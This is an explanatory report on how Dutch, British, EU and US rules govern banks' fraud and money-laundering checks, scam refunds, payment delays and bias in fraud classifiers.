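A bank can set its threshold for reporting customers by weighing the cost of missing a launderer against the cost of reporting an honest customer. Suppose it expects to lose €1 million in penalties if it misses a launderer and €100 if it reports an honest customer. It should then report anyone with more than a 0.01% chance of being a launderer, and almost everyone it reports could be honest. If people who send money abroad or receive a lot of cash tend to score just above that threshold, most of the wrong reports will be about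 them, even if the bank doesn't intend to single them out. Banks filed almost 250,000 reports in 2020 and 630,461 in 2025.

From July 2027, new EU rules will require Dutch banks to report only suspicious transactions. The FIU expects fewer reports based on fixed limits. It expects no drop in reports based on a bank's own judgement, the kind used in the surname count, because banks remain unwilling to take risks.

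### What the supervisors found

DNB supervises the checks that customers complain about, but it doesn't enforce the ban on discrimination. For its 2025 survey, it sent a questionnaire to 26 banks and 13 payment providers. Most of the banks had assessed the risk of discrimination in their money-laundering and sanctions checks, although slightly under half said they had taken no measures as a result. None of the payment providers had assessed this risk.

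Many banks judged the risk of discrimination partly by how much a process relied on human judgement instead of automation. DNB objected that algorithms can also be biased and discriminate indirectly, depending on their design and data. A bank that treats automation as a safeguard may therefore overlook the kind of problem that researchers found in fraud classifiers. DNB considered indirect discrimination the most widespread weakness in the banks' approach and the hardest to fix. It reports that large banks have since made significant progress in using AI, which is also subject to European rules on automated decisions.

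The banks' most common measures were clearer letters, staff training and anti-discrimination rules in their policies. Clearer letters may make a check less upsetting, but they don't change who gets checked. As DNB points out, the discrimination may happen before the bank contacts the customer.

Two-thirds of the banks had received complaints about discrimination, up from half in the previous survey. About a third of these complaints concerned money-laundering checks. Ten of the 13 payment providers had received no discrimination complaints, which DNB thought might mean that customers find it hard to complain. A rise in complaints is also hard to interpret, because some banks have become better at recognising them. The survey relies on the institutions' own answers and doesn't compare flag rates or error rates between groups of customers.

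In May 2026 the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), which supervises how financial companies treat their customers, published its own study of several large banks, *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken* (2026). The AFM offers the findings as guidance for the whole financial sector. RegAlert's *Combating Discrimination by Banks* (2026), a summary of the study, lists five expectations: a clear vision from the board, ways of detecting discrimination, an inclusive culture, suitable communication with customers and active collection of warning signs. A bank could make progress on all five without calculating a false positive rate for any group, but it would struggle to detect indirect discrimination reliably without comparing outcomes between groups.

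### How the ministers responded

The finance and justice ministers agreed with the Court of Audit that the fight against money laundering had not worked well in recent years, and called discrimination unacceptable. They said their new plan, from May 2025, already dealt with many of the findings. The auditors questioned whether the ministers felt enough urgency. The plan was the third since 2019, and the finance ministry had known about possible discrimination against Muslim organisations since April 2022.

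In April 2026, Heinen wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026) that it was primarily up to the banks to match their checks to the risk. In June he added that the banks' trade association was drawing up a standard to help banks stop asking discriminatory questions, and that a working group was looking for better ways to measure results, including the effects on the public. He promised parliament a progress report in the autumn.

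The working group could compare, for each type of check, how many people a bank questions, how many it clears and how many reports the FIU confirms. Banks don't record ethnicity, but they often know a customer's country of birth or nationality from identity documents and could use that for the comparison. This measure would be imperfect because many people with foreign-sounding names were born in the Netherlands and have only Dutch nationality.

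## Britain's refund rule for scam victims and its effect on blocked payments

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom a criminal tricks into sending money. This gives them a more direct reason to look for fraud than the penalties Dutch banks risk for missing a money launderer. In the first year, scam losses fell and victims got more of their money back. Payment firms also held more payments and froze more accounts, but they gave independent evaluators no comparable figures on how many honest customers this affected.

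### Who pays for a scam

The rule covers authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a criminal gets the victim to make a transfer by deceiving them about who will receive it or what it is for. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the victim's bank must refund the money, normally within five business days, and can then claim half of the refund from the firm that received the payment. The bank can pause the five-day limit while it waits for information, but it must close the claim within 35 business days.

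The bank can deduct an excess of up to £100 and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. It can reject claims made more than 13 months after the last payment. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities that pay through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, or CHAPS, which handles large transfers. It excludes international payments, payments for unlawful purposes and disputes with genuine sellers. It also generally excludes customers who move money to their own account at a crypto exchange and pay the criminal from there.

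A bank can refuse to refund a customer who is lying about the scam or who was grossly negligent, which means showing a "significant degree of carelessness". Customers have to take account of specific warnings, report the scam promptly, answer reasonable questions and agree to involve the police if the bank asks. A warning is specific only if the bank or a public authority clearly assessed how likely that payment was to be a scam, so a general warning that scams are common isn't enough. The bank has to prove gross negligence, and can't use its terms and conditions to shift that burden to the customer.

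Neither the negligence exception nor the excess applies to vulnerable customers, though the £85,000 cap does. Banks have to judge vulnerability case by case, asking whether a customer's circumstances, even temporary ones, led to them being defrauded. For example, a recently widowed customer might be vulnerable to a romance scam but not to a fake concert ticket.

These main terms were still in place in July 2026. The cap once matched the limit on protected bank deposits, but stayed at £85,000 when that limit rose to £120,000 in December 2025. The UK government's *A Streamlined Approach to Payment Systems Regulation* (2026) discusses proposals to abolish the regulator and transfer its work to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers.

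### When a bank can delay a payment

A British bank must normally get a transfer to the recipient's account by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* have allowed the payer's bank to take longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The Financial Conduct Authority says the maximum is four business days. If a customer ordered a payment on a Thursday, the bank would have until the end of Friday to establish its grounds and until the following Wednesday to decide whether to make the payment.

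The delay can last only as long as the bank needs to decide whether to make the payment (Financial Institutions News, *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October*, 2024). The bank must tell the customer about the delay and is liable for any resulting interest or charges, such as a late fee on a credit card bill, but not for the customer's lost time or worry.

A fraud score above the bank's threshold may not be enough to justify a delay. If a model gives a group of payments a 2% risk of fraud, 49 out of 50 are legitimate, and the bank would probably need a more specific reason to suspect one of them. It can still show a warning or phone the customer before the normal deadline.

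### How the refund changes the threshold

Under the cost-based rule, a bank compares the cost of wrongly stopping a payment with its own share of the loss from a scam. Suppose that wrongly stopping a £1,000 payment costs the bank £10. If the bank must refund a scam victim in full but can recover half, a missed scam costs it £500, so it should stop payments with a scam risk above 10/510, or about 2%. The threshold would fall to about 1% if the bank bore the whole loss. A bank that bore none of it would have little financial reason to stop even a near-certain scam, apart from the risk of losing the customer.

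Before the rule, many large banks followed a voluntary refund code. They returned 68% of their customers' scam losses in 2023, while most other firms returned 17%. Firms that received the stolen money generally paid nothing. They now cover half of the refund, which gives them a much stronger reason to look for criminals among their own customers. A bank that already refunded victims in full now gets that half back. By this calculation, its threshold for blocking outgoing payments should rise from 1% to 2%, and it would block fewer of them.

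That doesn't seem to have happened. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that banks in the voluntary code had also strengthened their checks. They had other reasons to do so, including customers' trust and increasingly sophisticated scams.

The excess changes the calculation for small payments, and the cap changes it for large ones. This example assumes that the customer isn't vulnerable, that the bank deducts the full excess and that a wrong stop always costs the bank £10. The cap limits the refund in the last row.

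| Payment | Victim loses | Victim's bank loses | Receiving firm loses | Victim's bank should stop it above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £100 | £0 | £0 | No threshold |
| £150 | £100 | £25 | £25 | 28.6% |
| £1,000 | £100 | £450 | £450 | 2.2% |
| £200,000 | £115,000 | £42,500 | £42,500 | 0.02% |

The bank saves nothing by stopping a £100 scam and very little by stopping a £150 one. Frontier Economics found that the number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of lower-value scams. Banks' weak incentive to stop small payments could be part of the reason, although criminals may instead have changed their methods. The threshold for the £200,000 payment is unrealistically low, because wrongly delaying a house purchase would probably cost the bank much more than £10.

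The bank can't deduct the excess from a vulnerable customer's refund, so it bears £75 of a £150 loss and its threshold falls from 28.6% to 11.8%. For a £1,000 payment, the threshold falls only from 2.2% to 2.0%. The extra protection gives banks a reason to question vulnerable customers more often about small payments, but little reason to do so for large ones.

Criminals also have a reason to use payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses through crypto exchanges rose from around £59 million to £153 million. Most people Frontier Economics interviewed believed criminals had moved some of their activity to payments outside the rule, though crypto scams were already growing before it began. Some firms restricted crypto payments even though the rule doesn't cover them. Banks can still lose money on excluded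 payments because the Financial Ombudsman Service sometimes orders refunds the rule doesn't require.

### Refunds and losses since the rule began

Frontier Economics estimates that losses from scams over Faster Payments were 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The firms with the highest rates of outgoing scams improved most. The five worst cut their rates by 43% to 88%, while changes at the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

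This pattern suggests that liability made a difference, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period often do better in the next anyway. The rule applied to the whole market at once, so there was no similar group of exempt firms for comparison. The interviews give more direct evidence. At one firm outside the old code, the prospect of paying refunds led the chief executive to review its fraud controls. The firm introduced new machine-learning models and a system for holding risky payments, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast.

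The first-year improvement may not have lasted. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP fraud cost £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. That figure comes from UK Finance, the banking trade association, which includes international payments and counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counted scams by when they happened. Victims can take 18 months to report an investment scam, so some of the 2026 losses may date from 2024.

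Refund rates depend on which losses they include. Frontier Economics found that firms refunded 65% of all confirmed scam losses after the rule began, up from 54%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a rate of 88% for the period up to March 2026, but that figure includes only claims that firms accepted as at least partly refundable. Neither figure measures how many legitimate payments the firms stopped.

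A victim's chance of a refund still depends on the bank. Refund rates ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because firms recorded scams differently and their customers fell for different types of scam. One firm rejected 28% of claims by value because it thought customers hadn't been careful enough, while most larger firms rejected less than 1%, or none, for that reason.

Neither the regulator's figures nor the evaluation breaks down refunds by age, income or ethnicity. Frontier Economics reports that vulnerable customers made 17% of claims, but the share ranged from 2% to 38% between firms. This wide range probably reflects differences in how firms judge vulnerability as well as in who their customers are.

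### Delayed payments and closed accounts

There is much less evidence on honest customers whose banks delayed their payments. Frontier Economics received no comparable data from firms on how many payments they held, how many were legitimate or what their false positive rates were. It relied mainly on interviews and surveys. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another said it held more payments at first, but that fewer genuine ones triggered its checks over time.

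The Financial Ombudsman Service reported relatively few complaints about delays. This is only weak evidence that delays do little harm, since someone whose payment arrives two days late may be annoyed but not complain formally. Delays can harm businesses more, for instance if they can't pay their staff on time.

One firm told the evaluators that it concentrated its checks on customers likely to fall for a scam, including "the elderly with a lot of balance in their account". Honest older customers at that firm probably face more questions as a result. But this describes one firm's policy, not a measured difference in flag rates, and it can't show whether the firm makes more mistakes about older people.

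Even a firm with good records would find its false positive rate hard to measure. In card fraud, the bank can ask cardholders whether they made the payment. But a scam victim did make the payment, and may insist it is genuine because they still believe the criminal. Frontier Economics describes specialist teams that try to persuade such customers to reconsider. A customer making a legitimate payment may also abandon it to avoid more questions, and the bank may then count it as a prevented scam.

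Firms also froze and closed accounts they suspected of receiving stolen money, but the evaluation doesn't give the number of closures. A wrongful freeze can leave someone unable to pay rent or bills, as happened at Bank of America. Frontier Economics concludes that the risk of customers losing access to banking is limited, but this conclusion relies heavily on larger firms' own expectations. A consumer organisation described the effect of freezes and delays on a scam victim who could hardly move around and relied on online banking.

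### Fraud markers shared through Cifas

A bank that closes an account over suspected fraud may also warn other firms. Many British banks, lenders and phone companies do this by adding an entry, called a marker, to a shared fraud database run by the non-profit organisation Cifas. Some firms told Frontier Economics that they used Cifas checks to identify risky applicants, so one firm's wrong marker can lead many others to treat the same person as risky.

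A firm can file a marker without a criminal conviction, but it needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud, and evidence strong enough to take to the police. A fraud score or an unexplained payment alone doesn't meet this standard. For a suspected money mule, who receives stolen money and passes it on, the hardest question is usually whether they knew the money might be stolen.

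A marker normally lasts six years, so an 18-year-old who lends an account to a friend could still have one at 23. Other firms are supposed to make their own enquiries rather than reject the person automatically, but a marker can still make it very hard to get a bank account, a loan or a phone contract.

Someone who thinks a marker is wrong can complain to the firm that filed it and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can tell the firm to have it removed. The share of complaints that succeed would be a poor guide to the share of markers that are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 markers were wrong, but only 40 people complained and 20 won, the ombudsman would overturn half the markers it looked at, although only a tenth of all markers were wrong. Many people find out about a marker only after several firms have turned them down.

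Criminals often recruit students and other young adults as mules, so young people may be more likely to have a marker. A higher rate of markers alone wouldn't show that banks more often mistake honest young people for mules. Neither the regulator's refund figures nor Frontier Economics' evaluation gives the number of markers, the number of successful challenges or the ages of the people marked.

### Protecting victims and honest customers

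Making firms pay has clear advantages. A bank can see patterns across millions of payments that a victim can't, and can spread the cost of refunds over all its customers. Preventing a scam is also better than refunding the victim. In the regulator's survey of victims, only 15% said the scam had no long-term effect on them, and 21% felt depressed or anxious.

Frontier Economics estimates that the policies cost firms £44 million to £56 million a year, excluding refunds. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in losses leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But this leaves out the cost of delays to customers, which the regulator had earlier estimated at £6 million to £25 million a year. Including it would put the result between a loss of £8 million and a gain of £23 million. Frontier Economics thinks scams would have increased without the rule, in which case the true benefit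 is larger.

Splitting the refund equally between the two firms gives the sending bank the right threshold for stopping payments only if it also bears half the cost of a wrong stop. Suppose that wrongly stopping a £1,000 payment costs the bank £10 and the customer £30. Counting everyone's costs, the bank should stop the payment when the risk of a scam is above 40/1,040, or 3.8%. The bank bears half of the scam loss but only a quarter of the cost of a wrong stop, so it stops payments above 2%. If it had to pay a wrongly delayed customer £10 in compensation, it would bear half of both costs and its threshold would rise to 3.8%, letting more scams through but delaying fewer honest customers.

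If a wrong stop cost the customer less than £10, the bank's 2% threshold would be too high, and the bank would miss scams worth stopping. The right compensation therefore depends on how much harm delays do, which the evaluators couldn't measure. It would also need to vary with the payment, since delaying a house purchase does far more harm than delaying a birthday present.

Better information could reduce both kinds of mistake. The victim's bank knows how its customer usually pays, while the receiving firm knows how old the recipient's account is and whether money leaves as soon as it arrives. Firms told Frontier Economics that sharing such data in real time was still difficult, partly because it works only if most firms take part and because smaller firms may spend more on it than they gain. A receiving firm that is unsure about one payment could hold just that money instead of freezing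 the whole account.

Another option is to stop more scams before they reach a bank. By the regulator's figures, 69% of scams start on online platforms, but these scams account for only 30% of losses. Scams that start with calls and texts account for another 31%. UK Finance wants stronger duties on technology and telecoms companies. If these companies blocked more fake adverts and calls, banks would have fewer scams to catch, and honest payers would not be affected. Making the companies share the refunds would also raise the threshold at which banks block payments. If an online platform paid a third of a £1,000 refund and the two payment firms split the rest equally, the victim's bank would pay £333 instead of £500, and its threshold would rise from 2% to 2.9%.

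The regulator already requires firms to report claims and refunds. It could also require them to report how many payments they hold, how long customers wait and how many payments they release, with separate figures by age and for vulnerable customers. Some released payments would turn out to be scams, so firms would have to update the figures as victims came forward.

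## The European Union's exemption for fraud detection in the AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in 2024, will require checks on whether systems that score people's credit make more mistakes about some groups than others, but it exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Since July 2026 the Act has let banks use sensitive data, such as customers' ethnicity, to look for bias in their fraud classifiers, but it doesn't require them to. A wrongly flagged customer has to rely on other laws, mainly those on data protection, access to bank accounts and discrimination.

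### What the exception covers

The Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on a list of "high-risk" uses and regulates most others lightly. The list is in Annex III, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with this year's changes. Point 5(b), which didn't change, covers systems used to assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, but excludes systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

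According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*, part of the Act's preamble, credit scores are high-risk because they determine who can get money, housing, electricity or a phone contract, and because they can perpetuate discrimination by ethnic origin, gender, disability or age. The recital's exception is narrower than the annex's, covering only fraud detection systems "provided for by Union law". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override the law's main text, so the wider wording in the annex probably prevails.

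The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no exception for fraud detection. *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector* (Mazzini and Bagni, 2023) describes how the European Parliament added one in its 2023 negotiating position. Many fraud classifiers would have been outside the high-risk list even without it, because the list is exhaustive and a model that detects stolen cards doesn't assess whether the cardholder can repay a loan. Deleting the exception would therefore bring in only those fraud systems that also score credit. To cover the rest, legislators would have to add fraud detection to the list.

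Other parts of the list have no exception for fraud detection. A system that a public authority uses to decide whether someone is entitled to essential benefits is high-risk, so a benefits agency that uses AI to screen claimants for fraud may face duties that a bank screening its customers does not.

The Act's bans also apply to fraud classifiers. One ban covers systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A score based on the details of a suspicious payment is much less likely to break this ban than one that predicts which customers will commit crimes.

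### The duties an excepted system escapes

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it, and a bank that builds its own model is both. Mazzini and Bagni summarise the main requirements for high-risk systems, and a presentation from the Bank of Finland lists what deployers must tell the people affected. The assessment in the last row comes from Article 27 of the Act as adopted in 2024.

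| Duty for a high-risk system | Who has it | What it would involve for a fraud classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the data for bias and correct it | Provider | Looking for wrong labels or missing outcomes that harm one group |
| Document accuracy for particular groups and any discriminatory effects | Provider | Comparing errors by age, for example, and keeping signed test reports |
| Manage risks and monitor the system in use | Provider | Checking whether a gap grows after retraining |
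| Provide human oversight | Both | Letting trained staff overrule a flag |
| Inform people and explain decisions on request | Deployer | Giving a rejected applicant a reason |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before use | Deployer | Considering who might lose access to an account |

Providers of credit-scoring systems check their own compliance with these duties, so no independent auditor has to test the model before a bank uses it, though financial supervisors can inspect it later. The Act also sets no maximum gap in false positive rates (FPRs) between groups. Because fraud is rare, a provider could report accuracy by group without revealing much about false positives.

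The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the deadline for systems on the Annex III list to meet the high-risk requirements moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, credit-scoring systems don't have to meet those requirements yet, so the exception for fraud detection makes little practical difference.

### Where fraud detection ends and credit scoring begins

In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines won't bind the courts.

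Under the draft, the exception applies if fraud detection is a system's main intended purpose. A system that scores card payments for fraud clearly qualifies, since it detects payments that don't fit the cardholder's habits. EU payment rules already require payment providers to monitor transactions for fraud, so the system fits the narrower recital as well. It could probably use a credit score as a feature. The law firm William Fry reads the draft as letting a separate system use a high-risk system's output, as long as the separate system only performs a task that isn't high-risk.

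An account-opening score, like the one used by the bank in Feedzai's studies, is probably excepted too, since the Commission's typical example is a tool that spots forged identity documents or income statements in credit applications. But a bank might label as fraud both a fraudster who spends up to the limit on a new credit card and disappears, and an honest customer who spends up to the limit and then loses their job. Its model would then partly learn to predict who won't repay. The Commission defines creditworthiness as the ability and willingness to pay, so such a model might count as credit scoring even if the bank calls it a fraud classifier.

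A single score that a bank uses equally for fraud and credit would be high-risk, because fraud detection would not be its main purpose. A fraud model whose score feeds into a separate credit model is harder to classify. The draft guidelines leave a fraud system outside the high-risk category even if the bank also uses its output to assess credit. Yet they also treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so that companies can't escape the rules by splitting a system up. The final guidelines would need to clarify which passage applies.

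Suppose a bank screens applicants for fraud and sends only those who pass to a credit model. The fraud model wrongly rejects 10% of honest older applicants and 4% of honest younger ones. The credit model then approves 80% of the remaining honest applicants in each group.

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly rejected by the fraud model | 100 | 40 |
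| Assessed by the credit model | 900 | 960 |
| Approved | 720 | 768 |
| Approval rate in tests of the credit model | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate for all honest applicants | 72% | 77% |

If the bank tests only the credit model, it will find no difference between the groups, because the tests leave out everyone the fraud model rejected.

### Arguments over the exemption

The Electronic Money Association, a trade body, supports the exemption. In its response to the Commission's consultation, it asked for the exemption to cover money-laundering checks and other fraud compliance systems too, so that the Act would treat them consistently (EMA, 2025). The draft guidelines don't extend the exemption to money-laundering checks, but they don't class those checks as high-risk unless a bank also uses them to assess credit.

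One reason to exempt fraud detection is that fraudsters change their methods, so banks need to update their models quickly. A bank that had to repeat its compliance checks after every substantial change might keep an outdated model in use for longer, and customers would lose money to fraud that a newer model would have caught. However, the Act lets providers of high-risk systems plan and document some changes in advance, which could cover much routine retraining.

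Secrecy is another argument for the exemption. If a bank tells rejected applicants that a newly created email address raised their fraud score, fraudsters will use older addresses next time. This is a good argument against giving detailed explanations to everyone the bank rejects, but a much weaker one against measuring error rates. The bank could give a supervisor the false positive rate for each age group in confidence, without publishing anything about the features its model uses.

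Finance Watch, a non-profit that campaigns on financial regulation, called for the EU to class AI used in providing any retail financial service as high-risk, according to MLex's *Don’t delay EU AI rules, address risks unique to retail finance* (2025). Taken literally, that would include fraud classifiers. Finance Watch also asked for common rules on liability for harm caused by AI, which could make it easier for customers to claim compensation after a wrongful freeze.

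The Commission's own guidelines provide a strong argument against the exemption. They list bank accounts and payment services among the essential private services that people need to take part in society. Someone who loses an account because of a wrong fraud flag is no better off than someone who loses it because of a wrong credit score. Outsiders can't check how often wrong fraud flags lead to lost accounts, because only the banks have the records.

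The arguments about speed and secrecy apply mostly to the full set of high-risk duties. They would be much weaker against a requirement to measure error rates by group once a year and report them to a supervisor.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A bank can already compare error rates by age, because it knows its customers' dates of birth. Comparing them by ethnicity is harder, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not age or sex. Estimating ethnicity from other information may not avoid this prohibition. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can fall into a special category if it reveals such a characteristic indirectly, so a bank that sorted customers by foreign-sounding surnames,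 as the Dutch auditors did, would probably need a legal basis for using special-category data.

Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, explains that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for bias and take measures to correct it. In the original Act, Article 10(5) let only these providers use special categories of data for this purpose, under strict conditions. Because fraud classifiers were excepted from the high-risk category, their providers had neither the duty to look for bias nor this permission to use the data they would need.

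The "digital omnibus" on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, closed this gap. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that it entered into force on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the wider permission to use sensitive data and the later deadlines for high-risk systems among the main changes.

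The new permission is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. It covers providers and deployers of AI systems that aren't high-risk, so it includes both a company that sells a fraud classifier and a bank that uses one. The possible bias must be likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. A bank must also meet these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
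- The bank limits reuse of the data, protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation, and controls and records who sees it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The bank deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The bank records why it needed the data.

The first condition needn't be a serious obstacle, because Feedzai's experiments showed that synthetic applications can be a poor guide to real ones, which would help a bank justify using real data. The ban on sharing is more of a problem when a bank buys its model from another company, since the bank would probably have to run the comparison itself and tell the supplier only the results. Because the bank must delete the data, the permission is also poorly suited to separate thresholds by ethnicity, which require the bank to know each customer's group at every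 decision.

Banks would still have to obtain the data. Suppose 20,000 honest customers state their ethnicity in a voluntary survey, 2,000 of them from one minority, and the bank wrongly flags 1% of people in every group over a year. It would wrongly flag about 20 people from the minority, but chance could easily make that 11 or 29, a false positive rate of 0.55% or 1.45%. A survey of this size could reveal a very large gap but might miss a moderate one. People who distrust their bank may also be less likely to answer.

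BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that looking for bias should not become a general excuse for using more sensitive data. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities similarly recommended in January 2026 that such use remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text requires strict necessity and applies the same safeguards to fraud classifiers as to high-risk systems.

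The bigger weakness is that using the permission is voluntary. Article 4a "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction" in systems that aren't high-risk. A bank that suspects its model is unfair may prefer not to measure a gap that customers could later use against it in court.

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR gives individual customers some protection that doesn't depend on the AI Act. Under Article 22, which has applied since May 2018, an organisation generally can't make a decision about someone solely by automated means if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and includes safeguards. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law may authorise such decisions.

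If a bank relies on a contract or consent, the customer can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A refused account or a frozen salary probably has serious enough effects for Article 22 to apply. A single declined card payment often won't, although it might if the customer had no other way to pay for something urgent.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score for her. The court held that SCHUFA's calculation was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on the score. Under the opposite ruling, SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision, while the lender might not have known how the score worked.

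The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks, though the judgment was about credit. It also suggests that a bank can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends.

A 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice limits how far companies can rely on secrecy. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit check, and the court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. A bank could similarly argue that an explanation would reveal its methods to fraudsters, but a court or authority might still decide how much it must disclose.

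In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 to clarify when companies can use automated decisions. That proposal is in a separate package from the AI omnibus that became law in July.

These rights help a customer correct one decision, but they don't show whether the bank makes such mistakes more often for one group than for another. A bank could reverse every wrong decision that customers contest without changing the model.

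### Access to an account and discrimination

The Payment Accounts Directive gives anyone legally resident in the EU, including people with no fixed address, the right to a payment account with basic features. EU countries had to apply its main rules from September 2016. Each country must make sure that enough banks offer these accounts, though not every bank has to. A bank must open the account or refuse within ten business days of receiving a complete application, and must normally give its reason for refusing.

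The bank must refuse to open the account if doing so would break money-laundering rules, for example because it can't verify the applicant's identity. Countries can allow a few other specific grounds for refusal. A high fraud score is not in itself one of the directive's own grounds, so a bank may need to investigate further before turning someone away. The right to a basic account doesn't extend to credit. The bank in Feedzai's studies gave successful applicants a credit card along with the account, and it could refuse the card even if it had to provide a basic account.

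The EU's general anti-discrimination laws also apply to banks' services, but only for some characteristics. A directive from 2000 bans discrimination by ethnic origin in access to services, and one from 2004 bans discrimination by sex. Both cover indirect discrimination, which a company can justify only if its rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. If a customer shows facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove that there was none.

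The Court of Justice applied the 2000 directive to an anti-fraud measure in 2015. A Bulgarian electricity company had put meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but at a normal height elsewhere. It said people in the district often tampered with meters. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the measure could be justified only if nothing less harmful would work and the disadvantage to residents was not excessive. A bank that treats everyone in a postcode as a higher risk could face the same questions.

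The EU has no general ban on age discrimination in services, though many member states do. But the Payment Accounts Directive forbids banks to discriminate by age, among other characteristics, when someone applies for or uses a payment account. The directive is therefore particularly relevant to the gap in false positive rates between older and younger applicants. Feedzai's researchers narrowed that gap considerably, with little loss of recall, by training the model differently. Such evidence could make it harder for a bank to argue that its original model was necessary.

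### The payment and money-laundering rules still to come

The Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the EU's current law on payments. The Commission's original proposal, from June 2023, would require payment providers to monitor transactions for fraud and allow them to share some fraud data. Banks would also have to refund customers tricked by someone posing as the bank. Britain's experience suggests that making banks refund scam victims gives them a reason to stop more payments, including legitimate ones.

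The regulation was not yet law in early November 2026. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still had to vote on that text. The chair of Parliament's economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting it without amendments.

The new anti-money-laundering regulation is already law, and most of it will apply from 10 July 2027. It lets banks use AI in their checks, but requires meaningful human involvement in any decision to refuse a customer or end the relationship. The customer can ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, but these rights don't cover a bank's report to the authorities about a suspicious transaction.

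This may give customers better protection against a wrong suspicion of money laundering than against a wrong suspicion of fraud. Suppose a student receives £2,000 from a stranger and the bank's model flags the account. If the bank closes the account under the money-laundering rules, a person must play a meaningful part in the decision, but if it does so for suspected fraud, the student may have to rely on Article 22, which has exceptions. Banks often use the same payment data for both checks, so the student's rights could depend on which reason the bank records.

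## What United States discrimination law covers when a customer is flagged

A wrongly flagged customer's protection against discrimination depends mainly on whether the bank was offering credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers credit cards and loans, but not ordinary deposit accounts or debit card payments. Outside credit, federal law usually requires the customer to prove that the bank discriminated on purpose, which is very hard to do when a statistical model made the decision. Since July 2026, the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, has taken the position that customers must prove intent in credit cases too.

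### One customer in three settings

Suppose a bank's fraud classifier wrongly flags the same woman when she applies for a credit card, when she tries to open a deposit account and when she pays for groceries with a debit card.

ECOA bans discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, so it covers a fraud check on the credit card application as well as an assessment of her income. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which revises the main rule under the Act, lists the protected characteristics. They include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance.

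The bank must also tell her that it has refused the card, generally within 30 days of a complete application, and either give its specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The reasons must name the main causes of the refusal, for example that the bank couldn't verify her address. Saying only that her score was too low isn't enough.

Under a separate rule for age, a statistically sound credit-scoring system may use an applicant's age but must not count it against anyone aged 62 or over. An American bank that gave its application model each person's age, as in one of Feedzai's experiments, would have to make sure that being 62 or over never raised the fraud score.

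The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) doesn't apply to a deposit account unless the customer also asks for credit, such as an overdraft line. No general federal rule requires a bank to explain why it refused someone an account. If the bank relied on a report from an agency that records closed accounts, it must name the agency so that the customer can get a copy and dispute any errors. If it relied only on its own fraud score, it may not have to tell the customer anything beyond the refusal.

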